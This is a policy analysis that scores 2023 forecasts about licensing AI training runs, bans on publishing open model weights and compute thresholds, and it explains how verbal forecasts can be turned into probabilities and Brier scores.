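# Scoring 2023 predictions about restrictions on open-weight models and compute

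## The 2023 debate over open models and computing power

In 2023 governments, AI companies and researchers argued about whether the law should restrict the most capable artificial intelligence models. OpenAI, an American company, had released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. The subject had mostly interested specialists, but it soon reached legislatures. People on both sides made predictions. Some expected governments to license large training runs or forbid developers to publish their models. Others expected such rules to fail or to leave a few firms in control of the technology. By 6 December 2026, many of these predictions could be checked.

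The debate arose mostly because a finished model is a file that can be copied at almost no cost, while making one takes a huge amount of computing on specialised chips.

### Weights, and why nobody can recall them

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a mathematical function. It takes in text as numbers and produces other numbers, which a program turns into the next word. Its output depends on its parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts its training text well. The weights are most of what a developer has paid for. Anyone who has the file and suitable hardware can run the model. They can also train it further on their own data, which engineers call fine-tuning, whether to make it better at contract law or to stop it from refusing dangerous requests.

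Sam Altman (2023), who runs OpenAI, said in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* that the company shares the weights of its strongest models only with its partner Microsoft. Everyone else sends requests to OpenAI's servers and gets answers back, so OpenAI can watch for misuse and act on it. Models offered this way are called closed. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Most people in 2023 called such models "open source", which is imprecise because the licence may still forbid some uses.

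In February 2023 Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced LLaMA, a family of four models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and gave the weights to researchers whom it approved case by case. In early March somebody posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. The link led to a torrent, which has no central server to shut down because each downloader passes pieces of the file on to others. Meta's takedown requests did not stop the torrents, though one copy on the code-hosting site GitHub went offline, according to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*.

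In June, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote to Meta's chief executive about the leak. They complained that open models, once public, "will always be available to bad actors" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023). VentureBeat reported that supporters of open models took the letter as a threat, but the senators were right that published models remain available. A company with a closed model can quickly patch or withdraw it. The publisher of an open model can release a better version but can't change or recall copies already downloaded. A rule against publishing weights therefore has to take effect before publication, when nobody yet knows what the public will do with the model.

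### Training compute and chips

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Many people who can use a model lack the compute to train one. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) put the cost of creating the most advanced models at tens of millions of dollars, and the cost of running one at a tiny fraction of that.

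Compute is attractive to regulators because developers have to plan it before training starts, so a rule can apply to a model that does not exist yet. A compute threshold is the amount of compute above which legal duties begin. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that a rule might start with models that took more compute than any before them, and gave 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP) as a figure that would qualify. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, roughly the top speed of the best AI chips of 2023, would need 10^11 seconds, or about 3,200 years, to do that many. Ten thousand such chips would need about 116 days at full speed, which real training never reaches.

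Compute is a crude measure, as its supporters acknowledged. Anderljung and colleagues noted that better data and algorithms can produce an equally strong model with less compute. Altman told senators that a threshold based on compute would be the easiest to set but perhaps not the best. He preferred one based on what a model can do, such as help someone create new biological agents. Capabilities are closer to what people worry about, but a regulator can only measure them once the model exists.

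Chips matter for a similar reason. Training a leading model takes thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar processors. These are easier to track than a model file, which can cross a border in minutes, because making, shipping, housing and powering them leaves records such as invoices and electricity bills. A handful of companies design and make the best ones, so a government with power over those companies has some power over everyone who trains large models. Supply was also tight in 2023. *How the AI Landscape Has Shifted Over the Past Year* (Perrigo, 2023) cited that year's State of AI report, an investor's annual survey of the industry, which found that the shortage of powerful chips had strengthened the largest technology companies. Just after the LLaMA leak, CyberScoop quoted Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, as observing that policy discussions were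 already drifting towards control of both models and the computers that train them.

### From the LLaMA leak to Bletchley

On 22 March, less than three weeks after the leak, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter, which eventually gathered more than 31,000 signatures, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. It also called for officials to track large pools of computing power.

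Altman testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the hearing, he proposed a new agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences, and he asked the senators to spare small companies and open-source developers. Licensing had supporters in both parties. In June, Hawley included licences for companies working on generative models in his own list of principles, set out in *Hawley Announces Guiding Principles for Future AI Legislation* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley). Altman's enthusiasm had faded by May 2025, when he testified to the Senate again and Fortune (2025) judged his message "worlds away" from that of two years earlier.

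Meta went further in the direction the senators disliked when it released Llama 2 on 18 July, this time giving the weights to the public, free for research and commercial use. Meta (2023) argued that openness was also safer, because thousands of outside developers could test the models and find their faults. *AI Safety Newsletter #15*, from the Center for AI Safety, a research group that worries about catastrophic risks, argued instead that Meta had either ignored the potential for misuse or bet that some misuse now would lead to more safety later.

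Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union attended the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, they acknowledged that the most capable models could do serious, even catastrophic, harm, and promised to cooperate on research and testing. The declaration contains no licensing requirement, compute threshold or rule about publishing weights.

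### What the advocates wanted

The July white paper by Anderljung and colleagues is the fullest statement of the case for regulation. Its 24 authors came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, universities and policy institutes, and not all of them endorsed every claim. The paper covers "frontier" models, which it defines as very capable general-purpose models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety.

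"Frontier AI Regulation" (2023) bases its argument on three difficulties. Dangerous abilities can appear without warning, because nobody can test a general-purpose model for everything it might do, and users go on discovering new abilities after release. Safeguards on a released model are unreliable, since people keep finding prompts that get round them. Models also spread through publication, imitation or theft. The paper counts about seven months between OpenAI's announcement of GPT-3 in 2020 and a better model at DeepMind, and about a week between the announcement of LLaMA and its spread across the internet. It concludes that checks have to come during development, because a dangerous ability may show itself only after release and nobody can undo a release.

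The paper considers increasingly severe remedies. Experts, companies and officials would write safety standards. Developers would register their largest projects and report on them to regulators. An authority could then fine or publicly name companies that broke the standards. The most severe remedy is licensing, which would require developers to get permission before releasing a frontier model, or perhaps even before training one. The paper compares licensing the release of models to the approval of new medicines. It compares licensing their training to the special certificate that experimental aircraft need to fly in the United States, and adds that a model can be stolen before its developer releases it.

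"Frontier AI Regulation" considered licensing suitable only for the riskiest work, and only where other approaches looked inadequate. It warned that licensing the models of 2023 might burden developers out of proportion to the danger, that early rules could lock in a poor understanding of the technology, and that regulation can strengthen dominant companies. Its position on open models was milder than critics sometimes allowed. It called publication an important public good, but suggested that developers might hold back the weights of a potentially dangerous model until they could show that releasing it was safe, much as security researchers keep a software flaw quiet until the manufacturer has a fix ready.

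Anderljung and colleagues offered all of this as a conditional proposal for governments to consider, and did not estimate how likely any government was to adopt it.

### What the critics feared

Jeremy Howard answered the white paper within days in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). Howard co-founded fast.ai, a group that teaches machine learning and writes free software for it. His essay grew out of his comments on the white paper, whose authors thank him for them.

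Howard argued that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose tool will never do harm, whether it is an AI model, a computer or a pen. A developer required to guarantee safety would therefore have to keep the weights private and offer the public only a narrow service such as ChatGPT. The few people with access to the full model would then have far more power than everyone else. Rival companies, governments and criminals would all have strong reasons to get a full model, and could do so by spending something like $100 million to train one or through bribery, blackmail or theft. In his view, licensing would make this worse, because it would create a board that decides who may build the most powerful technology on the planet, and established companies would try to capture the board. He used "dislightenment" to mean a retreat from the Enlightenment's trust in ordinary people with education, votes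 and tools.

He also thought that control would fail to achieve its own aims. Weights are just numbers, he argued, and people would copy them. He considered limits on training compute impossible to enforce because people also use GPUs to play computer games, and gaming machines had more computing capacity than AI did. Volunteers could pool that capacity, as they had for Folding@Home, a project that uses idle home computers for protein research. To prevent this, a government would have to monitor personal computers or make every chip manufacturer build in surveillance.

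The essay's weakest claim is that compute limits are unenforceable. Folding@Home sends each volunteer a separate piece of work, whereas the processors in a large training run have to exchange results constantly, over connections far faster than a home internet line. Howard could cite early research on decentralised training, but by his own account large companies had trained all the strongest models of the day. His worry about concentrated power does not depend on the argument about gaming machines, and other people shared it. A 2024 essay from Chatham House, a London policy institute, makes the same complaint about licensing without claiming that compute limits are unenforceable.

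Howard wanted to regulate how people use models rather than the models themselves. He proposed liability for people who do harm with AI and mandatory disclosure when anyone connects it to sensitive infrastructure. Christina Montgomery of IBM had urged senators to take a similar approach in May, when she testified alongside Altman. Anderljung and colleagues had already argued that rules on use reach organizations that are easy to identify and hold accountable, such as hospitals and banks, but do little about a criminal or hostile state that has downloaded the model. Howard answered that such actors would obtain powerful models anyway, and that everyone else would be safer with the same tools.

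Howard could cite the LLaMA leak as proof that files get out, and advocates of restrictions could cite it as proof that control after release comes too late. The leak is weaker evidence against control before release, because Meta had already sent the weights to outside researchers. GPT-4's weights stayed in-house, and in October Nathan Benaich, the investor who compiled the State of AI report, told Perrigo that he saw no obvious way to clone the model completely.

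Howard and the advocates of the proposed rules agreed more about the size of the stakes than the tone of their exchange suggests. Howard set aside the case in which AI progress stalls, where he thought the rules would be unnecessary but bearable. Both he and the advocates wrote about the case in which AI becomes the most powerful technology in history. The advocates feared giving everyone access to it, while Howard feared limiting access to a few.

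### The four restrictions people forecast

The predictions of 2023 concern four kinds of restriction:

- Training limits: a government sets a level of compute or capability above which a developer must get a licence before training a model, or may not train it at all.
- Bans on published weights: the law forbids developers to post the weights of certain models, or makes them wait for approval, so that the public can use those models only through a company's servers.
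- Exclusion from app stores and hosts: the companies that distribute software and rent out computers, such as Apple, Google, GitHub, Hugging Face (the main public library of open models) and Amazon, refuse to carry open models or the apps that run them, by their own choice or under official pressure.
- Chip controls: a government decides who may buy, import or operate advanced AI processors, or requires the processors themselves to report where they are and what they are doing.

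## How a forecast made in words can be scored

People who predicted these restrictions in 2023 mostly did so in essays, interviews and social media posts. Few gave a probability, and many gave no date. Anyone who scores their predictions three years later has to decide what "probably" meant, what deadline to apply and whether a weaker law than the one predicted counts, while already knowing what happened.

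Knowing the outcome also distorts memory. In *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012) expected forecasters to remember a phrase like "fair chance" as a low probability if the event didn't happen and a high one if it did. The forecaster's friends and enemies can make the same adjustment. The only real protection is to fix the scoring rules before looking at any result.

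### Which statements count

A statement qualifies if it was made between late 2022 and early 2024, it concerns a restriction on AI models or computing power, and a stranger could check it against a law, a company's rules or the news. The last condition excludes many statements, such as "Regulators will strangle open AI", because two people could agree about every law and still disagree about whether regulators had strangled open AI. "The European Union will forbid developers to publish model weights" qualifies because it can be checked against EU law.

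In *Are Talking Heads Blowing Hot Air?*, Donaldson, Doubleday and colleagues at Hamilton College scored American politicians and columnists on their predictions around the 2008 election. They found only 11 clear and testable predictions in 30 articles by Maureen Dowd of the New York Times, and could not score "Obama will never be at his best around Hillary".

A lot of writing about the future does not predict anything. The examples here are invented.

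| Kind of statement | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | "Congress will require a licence for large training runs by 2026." | Gets a score |
| Proposal | "Congress should require a licence for large training runs." | No score |
| Warning | "Congress could end up requiring a licence for every training run." | No score |
| Conditional forecast | "If a chatbot helps to cause a disaster, Congress will require licences within a year." | Gets a score only if the disaster happens |
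| Story | "It is 2027, and Maya is queuing at the licensing office to train her model." | No score |

The white paper by Anderljung and colleagues gets no score because it is a proposal. Much of Howard's reply is conditional. Lehner and colleagues excluded all conditional forecasts, while Donaldson and colleagues excluded only those whose condition was never met. The second rule is better for AI policy because so many predictions in that field are conditional.

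Leaving out warnings is more controversial, since the vaguest speakers then go unscored. But giving "could" a number would favor them even more. Readers put "could happen" at around 40%. A warning treated as a 40% forecast would get a Brier score of 0.16 when nothing happened, better than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast, even though its author had committed to nothing. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, propose a test in which a passage fails to make a meaningful forecast if its readers assign it widely different probabilities. "Could" fails that test badly, as the survey numbers further down show.

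### What an entry records

Each entry has eight parts: who made the forecast, the date, the exact claim, the jurisdiction, the deadline, the imputed probability, the verdict and the score. The imputed probability is a number assigned to the forecaster's words. If the forecaster gave a number, the entry uses that instead. In a claim, "the government" means the one the forecaster was writing about, usually the US federal government.

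In an invented example, a columnist writes on 12 June 2023 that "Congress will probably pass a licensing law for large AI models by the end of 2025." The entry lists the jurisdiction as United States (federal), the deadline as 31 December 2025 and the imputed probability as 0.70. Congress did not pass such a law by the deadline, so the forecast scores 0.49.

There are five verdicts, all as of 6 December 2026:

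- Happened: the event took place, as the forecaster described it, in the right jurisdiction and by the deadline.
- Partly happened: one part of a compound claim came true, or something weaker or narrower than the claim did.
- Did not happen: the deadline passed without the event.
- Not yet due: the deadline lies after 6 December 2026.
- Cannot be scored: the condition never came about, or the wording gives no usable event or probability.

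Raters can disagree about whether a predicted event happened. In a test by Lehner and colleagues, which covered 237 predicted events from 14 documents by intelligence agencies and commercial analysts, two raters who both gave a definite answer agreed only 79% of the time. These raters did not know what the documents had predicted. A single scorer who reads the forecast before looking up the outcome could be influenced by it, which is another reason to settle the numbers in advance.

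### From words to numbers

Researchers have tried for decades to find out what people mean by "probably". In 1964, Sherman Kent of the CIA proposed a scale for intelligence officers that put "probable" at 75%, give or take about 12 points. A later study asked 23 NATO officers to put numbers on such words. According to its author, they were not using Kent's scale even though they knew it. *Perception of Probability Words* recounts this history and adds a 2019 internet survey of 123 people, mostly undergraduates. The median answer for "probably" was 70%, and half of the answers were between 60% and 75%.

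The epidemiologist Adam Kucharski collected far more answers through an online quiz, in which more than 5,000 people gave a number between 0 and 100 for each of 19 phrases. Kucharski reports in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* that "realistic possibility" produced the widest spread, although the British government officially defines it as 40–50%. Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, calculated the median for each phrase and the range after removing the lowest and highest tenth of the answers. Those figures are in the last column below, and the ranges in the second column mostly follow them.

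| Wording of the forecast | Probability range | Number used | Answers in the quiz: median (middle 80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "will", "certainly", "almost certainly" | 0.90–0.99 | 0.95 | "will happen" 100% (91–100); "almost certain" 95% (90–99) |
| "very likely", "highly likely" | 0.75–0.95 | 0.90 | "highly likely" 90% (75–95) |
| "probably", "likely", "I expect" | 0.60–0.85 | 0.70 | "likely" and "probable" both 75% (60–85) |
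| "about even", "a toss-up" | 0.45–0.55 | 0.50 | "about even" 50% (50–50) |
| "unlikely" | 0.05–0.30 | 0.20 | "unlikely" 20% (5–30) |
| "very unlikely", "will not" | 0.01–0.20 | 0.05 | "highly unlikely" 5% (1–20); "almost no chance" 2% (1–10) |
| "could", "may", "might", "possibly" | none | none | all three verbs 40% (15–60 or 20–60) |

"Probably" gets 0.70 rather than 0.75 because 70% was the median for that exact word in the 2019 survey, and the average answers for "likely" and "probable" in the quiz were 73% and 71%. Official scales roughly agree. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* gives "likely" as 66–90% at the European Food Safety Authority and 60–90% at NATO.

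"Will" counts as a probability of 0.95, although most people in the quiz put "will happen" at 100%. Columnists use "will" for things they aren't certain of, and under the logarithmic score a forecast of exactly 1 gets an infinite penalty if the event doesn't happen.

"Likely" is scored as 0.70 and "unlikely" as 0.20, rather than 0.30, because people don't use the two words as exact opposites. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) uses a benchmark from 20 studies of human readers, in which the average percentages for the two words add up to 85, not 100. But "there will probably be no ban" uses "probably", so no ban is scored as 0.70 and a ban as 0.30.

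A language model can now read old essays and assign the probabilities, but the same paper found that models and people interpret some of these words differently. The models ranked the words in the same order as people, but most gave "unlikely" a higher number. They also put "possible" at about 51% on average, against 37% for people, whose answers were split between those near zero and those near 50%. A fixed table of words and probabilities is cruder than a model's reading of each essay, but anyone can check it.

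A table that converts words into probabilities has a weakness, since it ignores context. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a study in Scotland, asked 19 professional avalanche forecasters what "likely" meant in their work, and 10 of them said 50% or less. One thought it meant that 8 slopes in 100 would avalanche. Most slopes do not avalanche, so a 10% chance may already seem high to a professional. Sweeping new technology laws are rare too, and some people who called one "likely" in 2023 may have had 30% in mind. The table still gives their forecasts 0.70, because that is roughly what their readers would have understood.

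To account for context, Lehner and colleagues gave several readers the whole document and averaged the probabilities they inferred from it. This works well when the readers agree, but they sometimes don't. One of the documents, an American intelligence estimate from 2007, described Turkey as determined to eliminate a Kurdish militant safe haven in northern Iraq. From this, three readers inferred probabilities of 0.70, 0.30 and 0.50 that Turkey would do so. Describing someone as determined to do something, such as a senator "determined" to license AI, is not a forecast that it will happen.

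Neither method can prove what a writer meant, so a bad score can come from the reader's translation of words into numbers as well as from the writer's judgment. Stastny and Lehner compared imputed probabilities from 41 intelligence reports with the prices on an internal prediction market and found the market more accurate. Mandel disputed that this showed the reports to be worse, and Lehner and Stastny published a reply. Printing the number next to the words makes the translation visible and seems to help. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) asked 924 people what range of probabilities the wording in American intelligence reports was meant to convey. Their answers overlapped with the official range by 32% on average when they saw only the words, and by 66% when the official range appeared in brackets beside them.

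### The Brier score

The Brier score is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome:

(p − o)²

The Brier score of a forecast is (p − o)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Someone who gives every event a probability of 0.5 always scores 0.25.

The invented columnist said "probably", which the table converts to 0.7, and the event did not happen. The score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49, nearly twice as bad as the 0.25 for a coin flip. If "probably" meant 0.60, the score would be 0.36, and if it meant 0.85, the score would be 0.72. Every reading in that range scores worse than a coin flip, so the exact meaning of "probably" affects only the size of the error.

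A forecast's score can depend heavily on the deadline. Suppose a forecast gives an event a 1.9% chance, a figure from a real forecasting question. If the event misses its deadline, the score is 0.019², or about 0.0004, which is almost perfect. If a later deadline lets the event count, the same 1.9% forecast scores (0.019 − 1)², or about 0.96, which is almost the worst possible score.

Squaring the gap may look arbitrary, but it has a purpose. Suppose a forecaster privately believes that an event has probability q, and announces p. The score the forecaster should expect is

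(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when p equals q, so an honest forecast gets the best expected score. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. The plain gap, without squaring, is not a proper score. Someone who believes 70% expects an average gap of 0.42 if they say 70%, but only 0.30 if they say 100%. With squaring, they expect 0.21 if they say 70% and 0.30 if they say 100%.

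The Hamilton College score had the related problem of treating "will" and "probably" alike, so sounding sure did not lower a columnist's score. Donaldson and colleagues added a point for each prediction that leaned toward the actual outcome, subtracted one for each that leaned away from it, and gave nothing for a hedge. They divided the total by the number of predictions and multiplied by ten. The economist Paul Krugman, with 15 right, one wrong and one hedged, got 8.2.

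The logarithmic score punishes confident mistakes more than the Brier score does. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A coin flip scores 0.69, and "probably" for an event that does not happen scores 1.20. If the event happens, a 1.9% forecast scores 3.96 and a 0.1% forecast scores 6.91, although their Brier scores are close, at 0.96 and 0.998. A 0% forecast that turns out wrong gets an infinite penalty, which no later success can offset. That would be absurd when a scorer has assigned the number to a loose "will not", so entries use the Brier score.

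### Cases that need a ruling

Many forecasts have no deadline. Lehner and colleagues supplied a time period when a document lacked one. Here, an undated claim from 2023 gets a deadline of 6 December 2026, which allows about three years. A claim that something will happen "eventually" or "in the long run" gets no deadline, and its verdict is "not yet due" until the event happens. The verdict then changes to record that it happened, but the entry gets no score, because the forecast could never have been proved wrong.

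Forecasters often get the event right and the year wrong. Daniel Jeffries writes in *Nine Big Predictions for AI in 2024* that he has often done this, missing the date by a few years or even a decade. *Judging political judgment* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2014) lists "wait a bit longer" and "it almost happened" among the standard defences of people whose forecasts have failed. Both defences are sometimes fair, since two countries may, for example, have avoided a predicted war only by luck. But accepting either defence would make almost any forecast of change impossible to prove wrong, so this report counts late events and near misses as not having happened. A forecast that was a month early therefore scores the same as one that was ten years early, but the entry gives the later date, if there is one, so that readers can make their own allowance.

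Laws are often weaker than predicted, so a forecast can be partly right. If its parts can be separated, each is judged true or false and scored on its own, and the forecast's score is the average. Lehner and colleagues did this with a sentence in the 2007 estimate, which said that outside actors were unlikely to be a major driver of violence or of stability in Iraq. Their readers gave each half a probability of 0.83. The raters judged the half about stability true and the half about violence false, so a single verdict on the sentence would have hidden the good forecast, the bad one, or both.

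A claim that cannot be split is scored on its literal wording. If someone forecasts a ban and the resulting rule only requires a report, the forecast gets the verdict "partly happened" and an outcome of 0 in the formula. Prediction markets, where people bet on events, have to make the same choice with money at stake, and the losers are often unhappy with the result. In January 2026 American forces bombed Venezuela and captured its president. One market had defined an invasion as an offensive "intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela", and it paid out on "no". *Mantic Monday*, a column on the blog Astral Codex Ten, attributes most such disputes to genuinely ambiguous rules, since nobody can list every possible outcome in advance. Literal scoring penalizes people who saw the direction of policy but overstated how far it would go, and it favors people who predicted that nothing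 would change.

Sometimes the predicted event happens for a reason the forecaster never mentioned. For example, someone might predict that a government will restrict chip sales out of fear of rogue AI, and the government might instead restrict them to win a trade dispute. The forecast still gets full credit, and the entry notes the different reason. Governments act from mixed motives and do not always state them, so a scorer who marked reasons would mostly be guessing. Full credit therefore means only that the forecaster foresaw the event, not that they understood why it would happen.

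A ruling on whether a forecast came true cannot correct for how hard the event was to predict. Tetlock and Mellers point out that it is much easier to get a good Brier score by forecasting the weather in Phoenix, where it hardly varies, than in St Louis. Most proposed laws fail, so someone who said "no" to every proposal would do well without knowing anything about AI. A comparison between two people is fair only when they forecast the same event, or events about equally hard to predict. Tetlock and Mellers also note that the Brier score penalizes false alarms and missed disasters equally, while the public does not.

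### What got written down

Few such comparisons are possible, because few people recorded policy forecasts about AI in 2023. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher and blogger, made one of the more careful collections of that year's predictions. Whenever she saw a prediction about AI, she set an email reminder for the date it would come due, and she published most of them in date order as *2023 in AI predictions*. The list has about twenty entries on what AI will be able to do, when it will match or surpass people, and whether it will kill them. None predicts a licence, a ban on publishing weights or a control on chips. Elon Musk, for example, predicts that AI will write a novel as good as J. K. Rowling's in less than three years. The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt gives even odds that a 2030 model will beat the median member of a university mathematics department on a set of theorems. One entry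 mentions a law, the European Union's AI Act, but only in a complaint that it has taken five years and still has not passed.

Even this list shows how collections become lopsided. A reader objected that it was full of people who expected very powerful AI soon, and asked where the others were. Taylor replied that she assumed long timelines by default, so predictions of them may not have stood out to her, and that there was "a selection effect". She then added several forecasts from sceptics, most of which commenters had suggested.

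Policy forecasts are open to the same bias, perhaps more so. In 2023, people who thought Congress would do nothing about AI had little reason to post about it, and others had little reason to save their posts. People who thought the government was about to outlaw home computers had a reason to post, and anyone who wanted to mock or share the prediction had a reason to save it. Suppose 100 people estimate the chance of a ban that never comes, and 90 of them say 5% while ten say 90%. The whole group's average Brier score is 0.08, which is good. If a collector finds only the ten, the average is 0.81, and the public debate looks far less accurate than it was. If the ban had come, the same ten would have averaged 0.01.

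Forecasts are filtered a second time after the event, because people repost their own successes and their opponents keep the failures. Which forecasts survive therefore depends partly on who collected them. Researchers can avoid this when they control the source. Donaldson and colleagues drew random samples from each columnist's work over 16 months, and Lehner and colleagues took every unconditional forecast they could find in a document. Nobody has a full register of what people said about AI policy in 2023 to sample from. The nearest substitute is to take every qualifying forecast from a text, not only the striking one, and to give weight to forecasting sites, which fix the question before anyone knows the answer and keep the forecasts that failed.

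## Licences and size limits for training

In the 2023 arguments about training limits, some people used "licence" to mean that a company would have to tell the government about a large training run, while others meant that an official could stop the company from starting one. Whether a forecast came true can depend on which meaning its author intended.

### How a compute threshold works

Developers can estimate before training whether a model will cross a compute threshold. They need the number of parameters it will have and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it will read. For each token the computer does roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and roughly four more to work out how that parameter should change. So, approximately:

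training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

Falcon, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi and one of the best available in June 2023, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about a trillion tokens. The formula gives 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1/40 of the threshold the European Union later chose (10^25) and 1/400 of the one the United States chose (10^26). GPT-4 lies between the two thresholds, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP as estimated by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such figures. So does the largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta published in 2024 and says took 3.8 × 10^25. A model between the thresholds could therefore bring legal duties in the European Union but not in the United States.

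The efficiency gains that Anderljung and colleagues mentioned also mean that a fixed compute threshold corresponds to more capable models over time. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor noted in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (June 2023) that the compute needed to train an image classifier to a given standard fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 15 months. If language models improved at that pace, a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train in 2023 would take about a ninth as much four years later.

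A fixed compute threshold can miss a strong, efficient model and still cover more models every year. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, which by DeepSeek's account did about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o on many standard tests. The model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took an estimated 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the European threshold of 10^25. The largest developers kept using more compute, and by mid-2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25.

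### Reporting, publishing and asking permission

Developers that cross a threshold can face duties, some much stricter than others. A reporting rule requires the developer to tell officials, usually in confidence, that a large training run is under way and what its safety tests found. A publication rule requires the developer to make its safety plan public, and lets the state punish it for lying or for ignoring the plan. A licensing rule requires the developer to get permission before going ahead.

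If the government does nothing, training goes ahead under a reporting or publishing rule but cannot start under a licence. This is the easiest way to tell them apart. A government's power to block or withdraw a particular model can look like licensing, but the model comes out if officials are busy or unconvinced.

Politicians blurred the distinction between licensing and disclosure. The agency that Altman asked the Senate for would have issued real licences. In Axios' *Battle brewing over AI licensing* (2023), Senator Hawley described a milder regime, closer to disclosure, with some guardrails that a company would have to meet to get its licence. He did not want rules so onerous that only the biggest corporations could comply. Senator Blumenthal agreed that smaller companies should be able to comply, but did not explain how. Microsoft wanted licences only for "highly capable" models. It preferred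 to define these by their abilities, but proposed using training compute until somebody worked out how to measure abilities properly.

Most of the critics' arguments were against having to ask permission. A small company can fill in a form, but it may not survive months of waiting for an agency's decision. Volunteers who build a model together also need someone to hold the licence, and Axios reported fears that open models would be the first to suffer for this reason. Both objections are weaker against a duty to report. Ben Brooks, then head of public policy at Stability AI, a company that published open models, was wary of a licence or a "line in the sand", but he wanted more money for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency, so that it could learn to measure the risks.

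*AI Regulation*, an essay on Stanford law professor Daniel Ho's website, treats disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing as separate proposals, each with its own technical and institutional problems. Most people in the 2023 debate distinguished them less carefully.

### What the critics expected

1a3orn, a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss the dangers of AI, imagined a licensing regime in *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* (2023), a set of four very short stories. The last is set in an America where three AI companies make more than half of all manufactured goods. An unemployed man who used to work on open models recalls that they were "shut down as too hazardous" in 2025, after a law forbade anyone to train a model with too many FLOP without a licence. Anything powerful then had to stay on a company's servers, and the big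 companies' profits doubled.

The other three stories are about the side effects of regulation. In one, a safety researcher cannot study a model's dangerous abilities because her manager needs her to satisfy a regulator worried about how well the model recognises tattooed faces. In another, a regulator approves computing time for defence contractors and refuses it to a team trying to understand how models work. In the third, the United States shuts down its own AI companies, and the research moves to countries that care less about safety.

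1a3orn's preface describes these stories as "archetypes meant to illustrate patterns more than they are predictions", although they look like forecasts and the one about open models has a date. Some of them are mutually exclusive by design, and 1a3orn did not expect all of them to happen. The preface does contain one forecast, which is that if heavy regulation of AI passed, 1a3orn would "strongly expect" the dynamics in more than one story to appear.

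Narayanan and Kapoor argued that criminals would ignore a licensing law, so the state would have to monitor data centres, and more of them as training became cheaper. They cited Falcon, which took 384 Nvidia chips and 60 days to train. At Amazon's prices at the time, $1.44 to $4.10 per chip per hour, training would have cost $0.8 million to $2.3 million. They estimated the true cost at below $1 million, because bulk buyers pay less. They conceded that a rule for only the most powerful models might be more feasible, but thought it would "at most, buy a few years of time" and would also entrench the companies that already led.

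The two complaints are in some tension, since a licence that nobody can enforce should not protect a monopoly. Both can be right if honest small companies obey the law and dishonest ones don't, which is probably what Narayanan and Kapoor meant. The result then depends on how many developers are willing to break the law, and their essay does not estimate that.

François Chollet, who created Keras, a widely used tool for building AI models, was blunter. In November 2023 he compared limits on the size or compute of AI models to limits on the size of databases, and wrote, "It's pointless and it won't age well" (quoted in Willison, 2023). He did want rules against reckless uses of AI and against monopolies.

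Howard similarly predicts in the essay's abstract that strict licensing and surveillance "will likely be ineffective or counterproductive". According to an extract in R Street Institute's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI*, one person whom TIME magazine interviewed in 2023 expected the decisions to happen in the agencies, the courts and the states. The extract contrasts this with Senator Chuck Schumer's call for Congress to act swiftly.

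### What the advocates put on paper

The advocates' main texts contain demands but hardly any forecasts. No major laboratory had announced a pause by September 2023, when the six months requested in the pause letter ended. Altman did not say whether or when he expected the licensing agency he proposed to be created.

In September 2023 Hawley and Blumenthal published a one-page framework for a federal AI law. Companies that built models like GPT-4 would register with an independent oversight body. To get a licence, they would have to run programmes for managing risk, testing models before release and reporting accidents, and the body could audit them. The framework contains no deadline and no estimate of its chances in Congress. The framework, the letter and Altman's testimony all count as proposals under the scoring rules, so none of them gets a score.

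This makes the comparison between the two sides lopsided. An advocate who called for licensing in 2023 and never got it lost a political argument but did not make a wrong prediction. The advocates' private expectations may well have been badly wrong, or quite accurate.

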